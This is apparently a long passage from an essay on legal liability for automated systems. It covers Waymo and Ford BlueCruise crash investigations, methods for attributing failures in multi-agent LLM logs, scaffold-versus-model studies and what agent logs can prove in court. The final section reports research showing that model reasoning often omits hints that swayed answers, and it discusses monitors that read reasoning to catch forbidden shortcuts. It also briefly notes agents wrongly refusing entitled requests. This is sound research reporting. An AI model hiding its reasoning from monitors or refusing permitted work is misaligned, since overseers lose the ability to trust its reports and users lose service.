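American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing. In September 2025 a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from the news media and opened an investigation in October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

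Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Its cars had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature had caused no known problem of this kind until Waymo changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After the change, a car that had correctly stopped for a bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off.

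This interface fault could occur without either feature malfunctioning, and a test of either one alone could easily have missed it. The new software reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo later traced the first known incident to 22 September. It installed a correction in every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

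Austin's school district had counted 19 illegal passes of school buses by late November and asked Waymo to stop operating while children travelled to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an NHTSA official asked the company whether it would comply. Waymo announced a software recall in December but refused to suspend service because it believed its latest fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

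On the morning of 12 January 2026, another Waymo car in Austin passed a bus that was loading children, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

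The worker is a good candidate for Elish's crumple zone, though human error is the obvious explanation. The car had already stopped correctly, and Waymo had designed a system in which one wrong answer from a person in another state was followed by an illegal manoeuvre. The Board has not yet established how clearly the worker could see the bus, how much time they had or whether the software could have overruled them. If the picture was poor or the worker had only seconds to answer, the design of the remote service would be the main cause. If the flashing lights were plainly visible, the worker's mistake would matter more, though a careful company would still expect mistakes and might require a second check before a car passes a school bus.

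Five human-driven vehicles also passed the same bus. This doesn't excuse Waymo, because the law requires drivers to stop regardless of what others do, but it complicates comparisons between robotaxis and people. Waymo maintained that its cars handled school buses better than human drivers did, whereas Koopman estimated that they might commit about ten times as many violations. His figure is a back-of-the-envelope calculation, so it is better treated as a reason to demand data than as a measurement.

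Koopman also asked whether the behaviour was old or new. If it was old, Waymo had missed it or left it alone. If it was new, the company's safe record over millions of earlier miles was little guide to the latest software. Waymo's recall report suggests the behaviour was new, at least for the fault it describes. This is a problem for any company that defends itself with its overall safety record, because a plaintiff can reply that the record comes from a different version of the software.

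The recall and the January incident also had different immediate causes, although the cars behaved similarly. Fixing a conflict between two software features would not stop a remote worker from giving a wrong answer. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked and what had caused the later incidents. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and many violations never lead to a citation.

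Waymo wrote the software, owns the affected cars and runs the fleet, so it would be the main defendant in a lawsuit whether the cause was the software or the remote service. Finding the cause matters here mostly because it determines what to repair.

### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car waiting in a queue and ran into the road between two vehicles. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph where the limit was 25. It braked before hitting her, and she reported minor injuries.

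No one has identified a faulty component. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) examines the broader question of whether the car was cautious enough for a place where children were arriving at school. Waymo said that its car had braked to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If this is right, the car reacted better than a person would have. But the comparison only covers how quickly a driver would have braked after the child appeared. A careful driver might have seen the queue and the school, expected a child to run out, and already slowed down.

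If the car was going too fast, the likely cause is the company's choice about how it should behave near schools. The planner could carry out that choice perfectly, so an engineer looking for an error in the log might find none.

The early accounts also differ on a detail that could matter in court. NHTSA's opening document describes the girl running from behind a double-parked SUV. The Board, which had studied video from a school camera and the car, describes a queue of vehicles waiting at a stop sign. A driver has more reason to expect a child to emerge from one of several cars queuing outside a school than from behind a single parked car.

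### Ford's BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise steers the car and controls its speed, and on some roads it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, though they still have to watch the road. In early 2024, two drivers using it in Mustang Mach-Es ran into stationary cars at more than 70 mph, killing one person in San Antonio and two in Philadelphia. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away before impact.

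The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) again listed the drivers' conduct first among the causes. The San Antonio driver was distracted, probably by the navigation system, and relied too much on BlueCruise. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, was travelling about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, and was probably distracted by a phone.

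The contributing causes differed. In San Antonio, they included the failure of Ford's systems to detect the stopped car and respond. The collision-avoidance systems probably could not handle a stationary vehicle at night when the Ford was traveling at highway speed. In Philadelphia, the Board cited Ford's "inadequate integration" of BlueCruise with the feature that manages speed. Drivers could use BlueCruise without that feature, or set the feature to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. At 45 mph, the car's warning and automatic braking would have been more likely to help.

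Ford had also given the car a camera to check that drivers were watching the road, but a brief glance ahead reset the timer for the distraction warning. The San Antonio driver kept looking away, glancing back at the road only briefly. The system also couldn't distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone in the same line of sight, so it would have allowed the Philadelphia driver to use her phone without a warning.

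Ford told CNN, in a report carried by KVIA, that the Board had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". Even if true, this may not help Ford much in court, because the Board criticised what Ford designed the system to allow, and a jury can find a design defective without any malfunction, as *Benavides* shows. Ford's better argument is that a drunk driver who was speeding and using a phone might have crashed in any car. That argument is weaker for the San Antonio crash, where the driver was not intoxicated.

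### Where the causes lay

Grouping the findings by where the problem arose shows how often investigators had to look beyond a single component. The entries on the Waymo cases are provisional.

| Case | Within a module | Between parts | Human | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Misclassified the pedestrian | New labels erased her tracking history; Volvo's braking was off | Distracted operator; pedestrian's crossing | Uber's safety culture; Arizona's oversight |
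| San Francisco, 2023 | Mistook a frontal impact for a side impact | That mistake triggered a pull-over | Driver of the Nissan | Cruise's conduct towards regulators, after the crash |
| Waymo recall, 2025 | None identified | New predictions set off an older feature | None identified | Still under inquiry |
| Austin, January 2026 | Not yet known | Car moved off after a wrong answer | Remote worker | Not yet known |
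| Santa Monica, 2026 | None identified | None identified | Child ran into the road | Possibly the choice of speed near schools |
| San Antonio, 2024 | Could not detect the stopped car | Glances reset the distraction timer | Distracted driver | Ford's design; lack of federal rules |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | Could not recognise phone use | Speed limits not tied to BlueCruise | Impaired, speeding driver | Ford's design; lack of federal rules |

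In all three finished investigations in the table, the Board named the person supervising the car as the probable cause, because each system relied on a human to catch its mistakes. That finding is a poor guide to who should pay, since a supervisor's inattention can be the most immediate cause of a crash even when the company is best able to prevent the next one. The Board took this into account in its recommendations. After the Tempe crash, it addressed them to Uber, regulators and the body that represents state motor vehicle agencies, and none to Vasquez.

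Faults in how parts work together generally originate with the company that combined them. Uber, Cruise, Waymo and Ford each chose how a classification, a warning or a remote worker's answer would affect the car. A system provider makes the same kind of choice when it builds a software agent.

These cases also suggest how much work a reliable answer takes. Uber provided comprehensive data, and the Tempe report still took 20 months. The BlueCruise investigations, hampered partly by gaps in the cars' data, took about 25 months. Texas and Pennsylvania generally allow two years to sue over a death, so a family that waited for the Board's conclusions about BlueCruise would have missed the deadline by several weeks.

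## Finding the failed component from an agent's logs

Few losses justify a 20-month investigation like the one into the Tempe crash, so a company that wants its money back from a supplier after a software agent's mistake will usually have to work from the agent's logs. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying, from the record of a failed run, the component responsible and the decisive step, where the run went wrong. They have tested how well language models can do this, but the right answer depends on what "responsible" means.

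### Which step was decisive

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a run as a sequence of steps. At each step, one component receives an input and produces an output. A component may be a separate agent in a team or part of a single agent, such as its planner. The paper defines the decisive step as the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails, and the responsible component as the one that acted at that step.

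*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses a different test, which comes from an earlier benchmark called Who&When. Under this test, a step is decisive if the run would succeed after correcting that step and continuing from there. If several steps qualify, the test selects the earliest.

These definitions sound alike but can lead to different companies being blamed. Suppose an accounting agent uses a planner from one company and a checker from another, and it receives a forged invoice for $60,000. At step 4 the planner proposes paying it. At step 5 the checker, which is supposed to refuse payments to unfamiliar bank accounts, approves the payment, and the money is lost.

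Under Liao and colleagues' test, the planner is the failed component because correcting step 4 would have prevented the loss. But the checker could still have refused after step 4, and the loss became inevitable only at step 5, so the checker is the failed component under Chen and colleagues' definition. Chen and colleagues intend this result because they consider a mistake recoverable as long as a later component has the job of catching it.

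Both components are but-for causes of the loss, since either could have prevented it by working properly. The $60,000 could be divided between them using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. The method starts with a run in which everything works, introduces the errors one at a time, and assigns the whole loss to the error that makes the run fail. It then averages the results over every possible order. If the planner errs first, the run fails only when the checker errs too, so the loss is assigned to the checker. In the other order, it is assigned to the planner. On average, each is responsible for $30,000.

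### When either error would have been enough

Suppose a hospital's agent has to send an urgent test result to a doctor. One component looks up the wrong address, and another attaches the wrong patient's file. The doctor never gets the result, and the patient is treated too late. Correcting only one of the errors would not have prevented the delay, so under the but-for test neither component caused it, although both failed.

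Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this by measuring degrees of responsibility. A component's degree is 1/(1+k), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that component's error. The outcome would depend on the wrong address if the file were corrected, so k is 1 and the degree is 1/2. The wrong file also has a degree of 1/2.

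Their example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote was decisive, so k is 0 and each supporter has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so k is 5 and the degree falls to 1/6.

| Rule | Forged invoice | Undelivered test result |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest step whose correction saves the run | Planner | Nobody |
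| Step at which failure became inevitable | Checker | Whichever component erred first |
| But-for causation | Both | Neither |
| Shapley value | One half each | One half each |
| Chockler and Halpern's degree | 1 each | One half each |

The degrees in the forged-invoice case add up to 2, so a court could not use them directly as shares of a loss. Such degrees can also hide differences between components. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example with three players, in which player 3 could have prevented the outcome together with either player 1 or player 2. All three have a degree of one half, even though the outcome could not have been prevented without player 3. The Shapley value reflects this difference, with two-thirds for player 3 and one-sixth for each of the others.

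*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule for failures that no single correction would have reversed. The rule is to choose the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. This helps when a failure can be partial, as in a report with several wrong figures, but not in the doctor's case. The doctor either gets the right result or doesn't, so neither correction alone would reduce the failure.

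Courts have dealt with two sufficient causes, for example when two fires merged and burned down a house, and American courts generally don't let both wrongdoers escape liability. One legal solution is the NESS test, which treats something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this test with the formal definitions. The wrong address is a cause under the NESS test because, with that address, the result would have gone astray whatever the file contained.

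None of these rules depends on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, the responsibility a person should have expected to bear given what they knew. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, illustrates it with ten marksmen, only one of whom turns out to be responsible for a death. That marksman's degree of responsibility is 1 and the others' is 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Negligence law is closer to blame because it depends on what a company could have foreseen, while strict product liability is closer to responsibility.

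The parties therefore need to agree on a rule before anyone analyses the logs. If a contract says only that the supplier of the "failed component" will cover the loss, the planner's supplier will argue for blaming the last missed chance and the checker's supplier for blaming the earliest error. The last-chance rule shifts blame from the component that produced a dangerous proposal to the one that was supposed to catch it, much as the Tempe investigation put the car's inattentive operator first. That makes sense for an engineer deciding what to repair, but it could let the maker of an unsafe planner avoid paying whenever someone else's checker failed.

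### What complete logs reveal

In April 2026, Chen and colleagues released TraceElephant, a benchmark built from three agent systems. Captain-Agent assembles a new team of agents for each task, Magentic-One has a fixed team under an orchestrator, and SWE-Agent is a single agent that repairs software. Software placed between the agents and their language models recorded every request and reply. Of 380 runs, 220 failed.

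Three people with experience of debugging such systems labelled the responsible component and the decisive step in each failed run. Agreement between their first, independent answers was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, suggested 0.667 as the lowest acceptable value even for tentative conclusions. The experts then discussed the doubtful runs until they agreed, so the final labels don't show this disagreement. In a lawsuit, each side would hire its own expert, and the two would not have to reach agreement.

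The researchers then asked language models to find the same answers. The main tests used GPT-4o, an old model by 2026. Among methods that examined only the logs, the best let the model choose which steps to open and also gave it the task's correct result. With this method, the model named the right component in 65.9 per cent of runs and the right step in 30.3 per cent. Without the correct result, these figures fell to 59.1 and 26.1 per cent. An investigator knows what should have happened in the case of a forged invoice, but may not in the case of a poor business forecast.

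Accuracy fell more when the researchers removed the record of what each component had received. It dropped from 30 to 19 per cent in identifying the failed step, and from 66 to 56 per cent in identifying the component. When they also removed the description of the system and its settings, accuracy fell to 17 and 54 per cent. The invoice example shows why inputs matter. If the log contains only the checker's answer, "approved", nobody can tell whether the checker ignored an unfamiliar account number or never received one, in which case the fault lies with whatever prepared its input.

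Replay helped a little. The model selected up to three suspect steps, and the researchers reran the agent from each one with an instruction that steered it away from the suspected error. They then checked whether its behaviour improved over the next three steps. This raised accuracy in identifying the step to 33.3 per cent, and in identifying the component to only 66.7 per cent. They stopped after three steps because chance increasingly affected longer runs, and because many of the tasks might have failed anyway. Such a replay can show that a correction improved the agent's behaviour, but not that it would have prevented the loss.

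Decisive errors were also harder to locate when they came early in the run. In Magentic-One, accuracy in identifying the step was 8 per cent when the decisive error came in the first third of the run, 19 per cent in the middle third and 52 per cent in the last. A bad plan often shows its effects only much later, when another component gets stuck, so the planner's supplier may benefit from any method that looks for the most visible mistake.

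### How newer models do

Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested more recent models on Who&When in October (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026). The full benchmark has 126 short failed runs, averaging 9 steps, and 58 longer ones, averaging 29. They do not state how many runs they used, but all their percentages are multiples of 1/63 for the short runs and 1/28 for the long ones, which implies test sets of 63 and 28.

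| Model | Component, short runs | Step, short runs | Component, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The best score for naming the failed step in long runs was 39.3 per cent, or 11 correct answers out of 28. With so few runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 24 to 58 per cent, so the ranking of the models means little. The difference in accuracy between naming the component and naming the step is much clearer.

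In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used all 126 short runs and got a similar result. The best method they tested found the decisive step in 45.2 per cent of them, compared with 11.9 per cent for random guessing. They point out that a low score may mean that the method is weak or that the record is incomplete. Who&When's record contains what the components produced but not what they received, and a better model can't recover those missing inputs. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21 per cent of Who&When's runs, nobody could reliably identify the failure from the outputs alone.

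Specialised methods do better on some data. Liao and colleagues had GPT-4o trace how an error spread from one step to the next, and it identified the right step in 50.0 per cent of Who&When's short runs and 32.8 per cent of the long ones. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, trained a model for this task. It found the right component in 81.0 per cent of runs and the right step in 63.3 per cent, compared with 32.7 per cent on the step for the best general-purpose model they prompted directly. But its training runs were of the same kind as the test runs. A court would want to know how it performs on the agent in dispute, whose runs may be unlike those it learned from.

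Zheng and colleagues also found that the internal activations of small models seem to contain more information about the failure than the models' answers do. A simple classifier trained on the activations of a model with seven billion parameters picked the right step in 47.6 per cent of the short runs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3 per cent. This may lead to better tools, but an expert witness would find it hard to defend a conclusion drawn from activations, because the classifier's output includes no reasons that the other side could question.

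### How far this is from legal proof

A method that identifies the right step in 39 per cent of long runs does not meet the usual civil standard of proof, which requires a claim to be more likely true than not. If the method's answer were the only evidence, the claimant should lose. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard.

Most of the accuracy figures for components are above 50 per cent, but average accuracy isn't the probability that a particular finding is correct. In Chen and colleagues' runs, planners and orchestrators were responsible for between 18 and 29 per cent of failures. Suppose a planner is responsible for 200 of every 1,000 failures, and a tool correctly identifies it in 132 of them, or 66 per cent. If the tool also wrongly identifies the planner in 80 of the other 800, 62 per cent of its 212 findings against the planner are correct. If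 it makes that mistake 160 times, only 45 per cent are correct, and the planner's supplier should win. A test on 28 runs is too small to show which error rate is closer to the truth.

An accuracy score also measures how closely a tool's answers match labels that assign blame by a single rule. Under TraceElephant's labels, the correct answer in the invoice example would be the checker. A tool that scored 100 per cent on those labels could still be wrong about the planner's liability, because both suppliers may have been careless under negligence law.

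An expert witness in a US federal court who relied on such a tool would have to explain its error rate, which judges consider when deciding whether to admit scientific evidence. The tool could still be useful before trial. If it narrowed a log of several hundred steps to five suspect ones, an engineer would have much less to read and could test each of the five and testify to the results.

### Changing the scaffold and keeping the model

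Engineers can also change one part of the agent and repeat the task many times, instead of trying to work out which component failed in a single run. In 2026 several research groups did this to find out whether misbehaviour comes mainly from the base model or from the scaffold.

Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, built a simulated bank with rules based on EU law, for example that a customer may withdraw from a loan within 14 days. Four open-weight models each handled 156 cases in five scaffolds, for a total of 3,120 conversations:

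- a fixed workflow that looked up the facts and asked the model for one decision
- a loop in which the model called tools step by step, with the full rulebook in its prompt
- the same loop, but the model had to search for the relevant rules
- the same loop with a long, harmless customer history in the prompt
- the same loop with a second copy of the model reviewing every action and message

Huyut scored each agent's actions, counting as errors both forbidden actions and refusals of things that customers were entitled to. Averaged over the models, the scaffolds performed similarly, handling between 87.3 and 92.1 per cent of cases correctly. But Qwen3.8-flash-next got 93.6 per cent right with the reviewer, the best of the four models, and 82.1 per cent, the worst, when it had to search for the rules. For DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, the scaffold made no detectable difference. This contrast is only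 suggestive, because the overall test of whether scaffolds affect models differently narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

The Qwen result allows the same kind of estimate as for a retrained model. The agent mishandled 17.9 per cent of cases with the search-based scaffold and 6.4 per cent with the reviewer. If the scaffold with the reviewer introduced no new errors, there is about a 64 per cent chance (11.5/17.9) that it would have prevented any particular failure. A bank's customer could use this estimate against the company that chose the search-based scaffold, although the rule that the agent broke would also matter.

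The reviewer reduced forbidden actions from 9.6 to 6.4 per cent across all models, but the agents got two-thirds of the 14-day rule cases right with or without it. Huyut suggests that the reviewer, as a copy of the same model, miscounted the days in the same way. If a planner and a checker share a base model, their failures may not be independent, and the system provider who chose that arrangement would be accountable for it.

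None of the five scaffolds tested gave the model a date calculator, which is a few lines of ordinary code, so Huyut goes too far in concluding that no scaffold can repair a rule that the model can't compute. In an easier pilot that stated the number of days, every scaffold got at least 97.3 per cent of cases right. The model miscounted, but the system provider could have removed the need to count. An error's persistence in every scaffold tested therefore doesn't by itself show that the model's developer should pay for it.

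Other studies disagree about which matters more:

| Study | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Safety Under Scaffolding*, March 2026 | Scaffold, for six models | Scaffold explained 0.5 per cent of the variation in safety scores |
| *ActBench*, August 2026 | Model, then scaffold, under attack | Model made the larger difference |
| *HarnessRisk*, August 2026 | Both, in 14 combinations, under attack | Scaffold could change one model's rate of successful attacks more than fourfold |
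| *V³AST-Bench*, October 2026 | Both, for coding agents | Scaffold mattered more for stronger models |

The 0.5 per cent figure that Huyut reports from *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) comes largely from question-answering tests, which gave a scaffold few actions to allow or block. *ActBench* (2026) tested agents that work with a user's files and accounts. Changing the model while keeping the same scaffold altered the rate of successful attacks by 84 per cent. When only the scaffold changed, the agent remained vulnerable in at least 73.7 per cent of the malicious runs with every scaffold tested. The scaffold comparison used one vulnerable model, however, and a scaffold that only filters some inputs may stop few attacks on a model that obeys almost any instruction it finds.

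*V³AST-Bench* (2026) supports this explanation. Weaker models caused harm in most scaffolds, while stronger models often caused harm in one scaffold but not in another on the same task. In *HarnessRisk* (2026), GLM-5.2 was the safest model in one scaffold and MiniMax M3 was the safest in two others. As base models improve, more of the remaining failures may depend on what the system provider built around the model.

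The result of a comparison also depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers test. If they test one terrible model and several similar scaffolds, the model will appear to matter most. *Safety Under Scaffolding* also notes that each scaffold it tested has its own internal prompts, so its results can't show which part of a scaffold made the difference.

In a lawsuit, the behaviour of the agent in dispute matters more than the average over many models. Suppose experts give the forged invoice to four versions of the accounting agent, 1,000 times each. The original pays it 50 times. The version with a comparable model from another developer pays it 5 times, the version with a better scaffold 10 times, and the version with both changes once. If the changes prevent old failures without adding new ones, the other model would have prevented 90 per cent of the losses and the better scaffold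 80 per cent. Both the model and the scaffold easily pass the but-for test.

The Shapley value can then divide the 49 avoidable payments. Replacing the model prevents 45 of them if it happens first and 9 if the scaffold has already improved, an average of 27. The scaffold's average is 22. The model's share of the $60,000 would be about $33,000 and the scaffold's about $27,000. These are shares of causation, and a court dividing fault would also consider how careful each company had been. The shares also depend on which replacements are used, and a developer could reasonably object to a comparison with a model that costs ten times as much or came out a year later.

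Besides the log, this method requires that experts have the original model, scaffold, tools and data as they were on the day of the failure, and permission to run them thousands of times. But it lets them answer the question about alternative designs that courts already ask in defect cases.

### Mukherjee and Chang's graph

Even a perfect technical analysis identifies only the component that failed. To connect that component to a person or company, Mukherjee and Chang propose the Operational Agency Graph, a diagram for judges and juries. Its nodes are individual people, organisations and AI agents. Arrows show who influenced whom. Each arrow is labelled with the kind of influence, such as a design choice or a user's prompt, and weighted heavy, moderate or light according to how much that influence mattered legally.

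The weights depend on three features of the AI agent. The goals its makers gave it are evidence of what they intended, its ability to predict consequences is evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards are evidence of how much care they took. Blame falls on the people and organisations behind the agent rather than on the agent itself.

In Mukherjee and Chang's example of the market report, the arrow from the developer is heavy if internal documents show that the developer rewarded the agent for collecting data quickly, that its tests had predicted copyright infringement, and that its only safeguard was a list of blocked sites. The arrow from the user is light if the user only asked for a report, but heavy if the user told the agent to bypass a competitor's access restrictions.

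The graph is most useful when two companies contributed in different ways. Mukherjee and Chang apply it to *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, in which rental applicants said that a tenant-screening score relied too much on credit history and left out the guaranteed income from their housing vouchers. The graph has one arrow for the vendor's design of the score and another for the landlord's decision to use it. The landlord can't avoid responsibility by blaming the vendor, and each company can see which of its decisions it has to defend. The case settled, so no court decided how to divide the responsibility.

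The weights are the main weakness. Mukherjee and Chang describe them as qualitative judgments, compare them with the balancing that judges already do, and leave them to the jury or judge in each case. They give no formula for turning one heavy and one moderate arrow into percentages, and they don't test whether different people would assign the same weights. The three experts who labelled Chen and colleagues' runs answered a narrower question and still agreed only moderately on the step, so two opposing lawyers would probably draw quite different graphs.

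Mukherjee and Chang's treatment of foresight could also backfire. They would hold developers responsible for knowing about any risk that their system's logs had flagged, so a developer could reduce its liability by building a system that flags fewer risks. Ramakrishnan raised the same worry about safety research. Mukherjee and Chang also suggest treating a model's training data as evidence of what its developer could foresee, though they leave the limits to the courts. A model trained on much of the internet has processed descriptions of nearly every danger, so without strict limits, almost any harm would count as foreseeable.

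The graph also treats the AI agent as a single node. This works in their analysis of the Cruise crash, because Cruise was responsible for the whole driving system. Waymo's and Mobileye's published plans for stopping safely, which they contrast with Cruise's decision to move the car after a collision, are good evidence of a reasonable alternative design. But in the invoice example, the graph would merge the planner and the checker into one node, so it couldn't represent the question their suppliers are arguing about. PocketOS's case would be worse, because Anthropic's model and Cursor's scaffold would become one node that belongs to neither company.

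The graph could easily give each component its own node, with an arrow from the company that supplied it and others showing what it received from other components. We could draw the arrows between components from the log, then run the agent repeatedly to test whether each one affected the outcome. If the log showed that the checker had received the amount of the payment but not the account number, the failure would trace mainly to whoever decided what the checker could see.

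## What logs and written reasoning can prove in court

The suppliers of the planner and the checker could argue over the forged invoice for years if nobody kept a copy of what the checker received. Most logs of software agents also contain the base model's generated reasons for its next step. Experiments show that these reasons often leave out something that changed the model's choice, though lawyers will be tempted to read them as testimony.

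### What a record has to contain

To reconstruct one payment by the accounting agent, an investigator would need at least these records:

| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of the base model and scaffold, with their settings | Whether experts are testing the agent that made the payment or a later, repaired one |
| Full input to each component, including documents and tool results | Whether the checker received the unfamiliar account number |
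| Action the model proposed | Whether the model asked for this payment |
| Action the software carried out | Whether the scaffold changed the amount or the account |
| Permissions in force at the time | Whether anyone had allowed the agent to pay new suppliers |
| Approvals, with what the approver saw | Whether an employee approved the payment knowingly |
| Time stamps from a common clock | Whether the approval came before or after the payment |

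Companies are tempted to leave full inputs out of their logs because they take up the most space, but failures were much harder to locate without them in the TraceElephant tests. It is just as important to record proposed actions separately from executed ones. In the case of the pill dispenser whose scaffold dropped a decimal point, a log with only the final command would make it look as if the model had made the error.

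A company can protect a log against later changes by giving each entry a hash, a short code calculated from the entry and the previous entry's code. If someone alters an entry, the later codes no longer match. This works only if an outsider holds a copy of the latest code, because otherwise the company could recalculate every code. Hashing also can't reveal an event that the company never logged.

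### Why a replay may come out differently

With a complete record, experts can run the agent again from any step. But a language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same input can lead to different actions. The accounting agent paid the forged invoice in 50 of 1,000 runs. If its supplier replayed the case three times, it would have an 86 per cent chance of seeing no error. Experts would need 59 replays for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the payment at least once.

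Switching off the random choice doesn't fully solve this. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a Qwen model 1,000 times with the randomness off, and got 80 different answers. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy they are. A different batch size changes the order of some additions and therefore the rounding errors, which occasionally changes a word and everything after it. The team got identical answers after rewriting the calculations, but a customer can't do that to a model on someone else's servers.

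The agent's surroundings change too. A supplier's web page may have new bank details, or the model's developer may have retired the version involved. Experts can feed the recorded tool results back to the agent, but if it makes a different request, the log will have no result to return. IMDA's group listed poor repeatability among the reasons it is hard to trace an agent's action to a particular human. Experts can use replays to estimate how often an agent fails under given conditions, but only the log can establish what it did during the incident.

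### How researchers test stated reasons

Reasoning models write out intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. To test faithfulness, they ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

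They can also cut the written reasoning short or insert a mistake into it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on that reasoning.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. When the hint was to stay consistent with an earlier answer, models mentioned it only 35.5 per cent of the time.

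These percentages depend partly on the scoring method. Three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates between 69.7 and 82.6 per cent. On hints about a professor's opinion, two of the methods agreed little more than they would by chance. An expert who cites a single faithfulness score in court should expect questions about the method used to calculate it.

The results matter most when a model's reasoning doesn't mention something. Suppose a screening agent rejects a 55-year-old applicant, and its reasoning mentions only her skills. The employer can't use that reasoning to prove that her age made no difference. Experts could test this much better by changing the dates on her application and running the agent many times.

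Which text the parties have also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) separated the reasoning from the final answer in 10,506 cases where a model chose the wrong option that the hint suggested.

| Where words linked to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

In *Lie to Me*, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale disclosed the hint more often than any other model, but in 92.5 per cent of cases it mentioned the hint only in its reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did not mention the hint in its answer in any of 819 cases. A victim who has only the agent's final message may therefore lack the most useful evidence, as may a Codex user, who can read only a summary of the reasoning.

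The figures are rough because Young searched for keywords. Some of these, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", can easily appear in an answer unrelated to the hint, and the search would miss a paraphrase of the hint. The count may also include some wrong answers that the model would have given without a hint.

### Whether the text is still useful evidence

*Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that researchers are too quick to treat a chain of thought as an explanation of what a model did. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used the technique also presented it as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in some fields where mistakes are dangerous, such as autonomous systems (17 of 27 papers).

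METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, published in August 2025, accepts that a model's written reasoning can mislead but argues that it can still be useful. METR suspected that the usual hints were too easy. A model can use a hint like "a professor says A" without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect the model to mention it. METR therefore gave three models mathematics problems they couldn't solve, along with clues of varying difficulty, some of which required several steps of working.

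METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning. Only three were plausible cases of a model neither showing its working nor mentioning the clue. METR also had a second model read the reasoning and judge whether the first had used a clue. It flagged 99.3 per cent of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of those without one.

As with failure-attribution tools, how reliable a warning is at those error rates depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 100 of 10,000 runs. The detector would flag 99 of those runs and about 376 runs without the shortcut, so only 21 per cent of its warnings would be correct. If other evidence already put the probability of a shortcut in a particular run at 50 per cent, a warning would raise it to about 96 per cent.

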